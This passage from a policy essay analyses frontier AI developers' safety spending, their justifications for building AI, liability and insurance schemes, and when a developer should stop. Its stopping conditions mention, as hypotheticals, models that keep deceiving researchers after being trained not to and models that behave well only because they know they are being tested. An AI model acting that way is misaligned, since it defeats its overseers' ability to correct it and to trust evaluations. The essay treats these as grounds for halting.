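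Without any safety research, the final model in this scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so the developer would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. If it used all its computing for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the work would take at least 17.2 months. The developer has 30 months, because development takes 18 at full speed and the delay adds 12. If safety research is only a fraction *a* as productive as Gan assumes, the work takes at least 17.2/*a* months. When *a* is below 0.57, that exceeds 30 months, and no plan can keep both promises.

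Under Gan's plan, the developer spends a year using all its computing power for safety, then develops its models at the original pace. Since its computing power has quadrupled by then, it needs only 12.5% of that power for capability research instead of 50%, and can use the rest for safety. The plan works if productivity is at least 0.69 of Gan's figure. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years' services and get nothing for the first 30 months.

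No company with Anthropic's expenses could survive 30 months without customers. The plan would sacrifice much less value if safety research were known to work well. At Gan's original figure, seven and a half months of learning would be enough, and customers would lose 4.1% of five years' value. He therefore recommends measuring how much safety research reduces the danger before promising anything. If safety research does nothing, one proposed limit on capability research would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because development would take longer.

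### What developers spend now

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provides the best recent figure for safety's share of computing. Safety accounted for about 6% of the computing power the company used for research and development between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research led by AI systems took about 12%.

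| Figure | What counts as safety | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026: about 6% of research computing | Work that Anthropic labelled as safety | Covers one week, with approximate labels |
| OpenAI, 2023: a pledge of 20% of the computing it had secured so far, over four years | Aligning superintelligence | *Fortune* reported in 2024 that the team never received it |
| OpenAI, 2024: about 16 staff, down from about 30 | Long-term risks from AGI | A former employee's count, now two years old |
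| Bengio and colleagues, 2024: at least a third of research budgets | Safety and ethical use | A recommendation, and broader than preventing catastrophe |

Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceX and the leading Chinese developers don't appear to have published comparable shares. OpenAI's pledge was smaller than it sounded, because it covered 20% of only the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total computing tripled every year, the pledged amount would have been 7% of the total after one year and 2% after two.

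Anthropic's 6% is a share of its research computing. If research took 73% of all its computing, safety took about 4.4% of the total, a little less than Gan's starting point and about half the lowest break-even share. Gan reports that Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, its safety computing would cost roughly $1 billion a year, which is a lot for research but only about 1/300 of Jones's 1% of GDP.

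Computing is an incomplete measure of effort. Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less of it than training frontier models does, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Some safety work needs people instead. According to the same report, Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 records of its AI agents' work each week for further checks, but only the 50 or so most urgent reach a human reviewer. More reviewers would hardly change the 6%, but they might catch more misbehaviour. Amodei's statement that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks is compatible with the 6%, because he includes informing the public and arguing for regulation.

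A high figure can also be misleading. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer but also easier to sell, whereas checking whether it conceals its aims brings in little money. An auditor could exclude projects the company would pay for even if it expected no catastrophe. If that removed half of Anthropic's safety computing, its figure would fall to 3%. In Gan's model, not knowing whether safety work also advances capabilities can add 5.9 percentage points of avoidable risk, while other kinds of uncertainty about how well safety work performs add less than 0.3 points.

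### What each justification requires

Each justification for building frontier AI commits the company that uses it to something beyond safety spending.

A developer that appeals to AI's benefits has to share them. It should also be able to say how much of its computing goes towards them, since a company that justifies its risks by the prospect of curing cancer has a weak case if it mostly sells office software. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) sets the goal that everyone should share AI's benefits and gives examples. In Burkina Faso, a team used Claude to turn clinic registers into charts that revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. The World Health Organization's Africa office now writes its daily Ebola report in under an hour instead of up to a day. These are real benefits for poor countries, but Anthropic chose the examples itself. Existing models already provide these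 benefits, so the examples don't justify building more dangerous models.

A developer that says it needs revenue to pay for safety research should increase that research as its revenue grows. Anthropic's quarterly spending on computing quadrupled in the year to mid-2026. Publishing the share of that spending that goes to safety research every quarter would show whether safety research grew as fast.

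Developers who justify their work by pointing to rivals take on the most demanding duty. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues as So8res that anyone who tries to build superintelligence must do "everything in your power" to change the circumstances they give as their excuse. People treat other pleas of necessity the same way. A surgeon who operates without anaesthetic because the hospital has none may be justified, but should try very hard to get some.

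Soares thinks Anthropic's leaders fail this test partly because they don't speak plainly. Soares says that when Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject. He came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". That is an odd way to describe a 10% to 25% chance, and politicians are unlikely to stop the AI race if the people building AI sound relaxed about the danger.

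Amodei can reply that he is trying to change the circumstances. He has called for a slowdown, proposed a law that would bind his own company and asked for coordination with China. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic also held back its own training. These steps have substance, and few chief executives ask for a government to have the power to block their products.

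But the $20 million that Anthropic gave to supporters of AI regulation is far from "everything in your power". It is about 0.03% of what the company owes for computing and infrastructure in the coming year. Soares's standard may be too high, since it could require a company to close if closing were the most effective protest. A fairer standard is that if rivals are the only reason a company is building something this dangerous, restraining them should be among its largest projects.

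The duty also depends on what the company would do without rivals. If it would stop, it owes the world a serious attempt at a joint halt. Amodei thinks stopping is undesirable even if everyone does it, so his argument commits him only to a joint slowdown. Any developer could show that it is sincere about joint limits by publishing the ones it would accept if the law imposed them on its competitors too. It would lose nothing if the competitors refused.

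Finally, a developer that claims to be more careful than others needs outside proof. Amodei writes that Anthropic's "track record validates the overall strategy", while *The MisAnthropic Statement* concludes from the same record that the company is unsafe. Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators monitor figures such as how it divides its computing. That will help, but a company can account for its computing carefully and still be unsafe. Evaluators would also have to estimate how much the safety work lowers the danger, and do the same at other companies.

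### Liability and insurance

Making developers pay for the harm they cause gives them a reason to spend more on safety, but only up to the value of the company. To deal with this, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed charging more for small accidents that could have been disasters. Suppose a model causes $10 million of damage through a fault that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. A court could add $10 billion, the expected cost of the catastrophe. But a jury would have to estimate the chance of catastrophe, which would be difficult.

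Compulsory insurance would make developers pay before anything went wrong. American nuclear operators must each buy $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, all of them contribute to a fund of about $16 billion. This gives each operator a reason to care how safely the others run their reactors. A similar fund for AI could pay for the damage from a serious cyberattack and would give developers the same financial interest in one another's safety. It couldn't cover extinction, so it can't replace limits on the most dangerous models.

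### When a developer should stop

Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. This is an important concession, but the condition is very weak. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe before selling it, whereas Amodei's condition lets Anthropic continue until it is convinced that safety is impossible. A company could have no idea how to make something safe and still not be convinced that it can't be done. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Unless Amodei gives his reasons, nobody can tell what evidence would count against them.

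No single experiment could show that safe AI is impossible, because researchers can always hope that the next method will work. A useful condition would name results that are bad enough to stop for, such as:

- **Failed repairs.** Researchers train a model not to deceive them, and find the same deception in its next two successors.
- **Failed tests.** Outside evaluators can no longer tell whether a model behaves well only because it knows they are testing it.
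- **Slow progress.** In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research at the usual share cuts later danger by 64%. If assessors found a cut of less than 45%, no plan could keep both the safety limit and the deadline.

The developer should also say which activities it would stop. It could stop training stronger models and keep selling the ones it has, which would be much easier to afford than closing. It could use the freed computing power for customers and safety research, although Gan notes that Anthropic has warned investors that its leased equipment might not suit a change of plan.

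Amodei names "we" as the judge. The people who would decide to stop Anthropic own billions of dollars of its shares, and the company's evaluators can publish their concerns but can't halt a training run. There might also be little time to argue. If CA23 is right that the company's lead will be less than a month, its leaders would have to recognize within weeks that their plan had failed, while rivals were catching up.

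People outside the company would probably judge better. Zarkesh was surprised by how much his views changed in the three months after he left Anthropic, during hundreds of conversations with employees of other laboratories, safety researchers and journalists. A developer could ask a panel with no shares in any AI company to decide whether the results it had named in advance had occurred, and promise to stop training if most of the panel's members found that they had. If Anthropic did this, its directors could still break the promise, as the company dropped its earlier one, but they would have to do so publicly and against the panel's finding.
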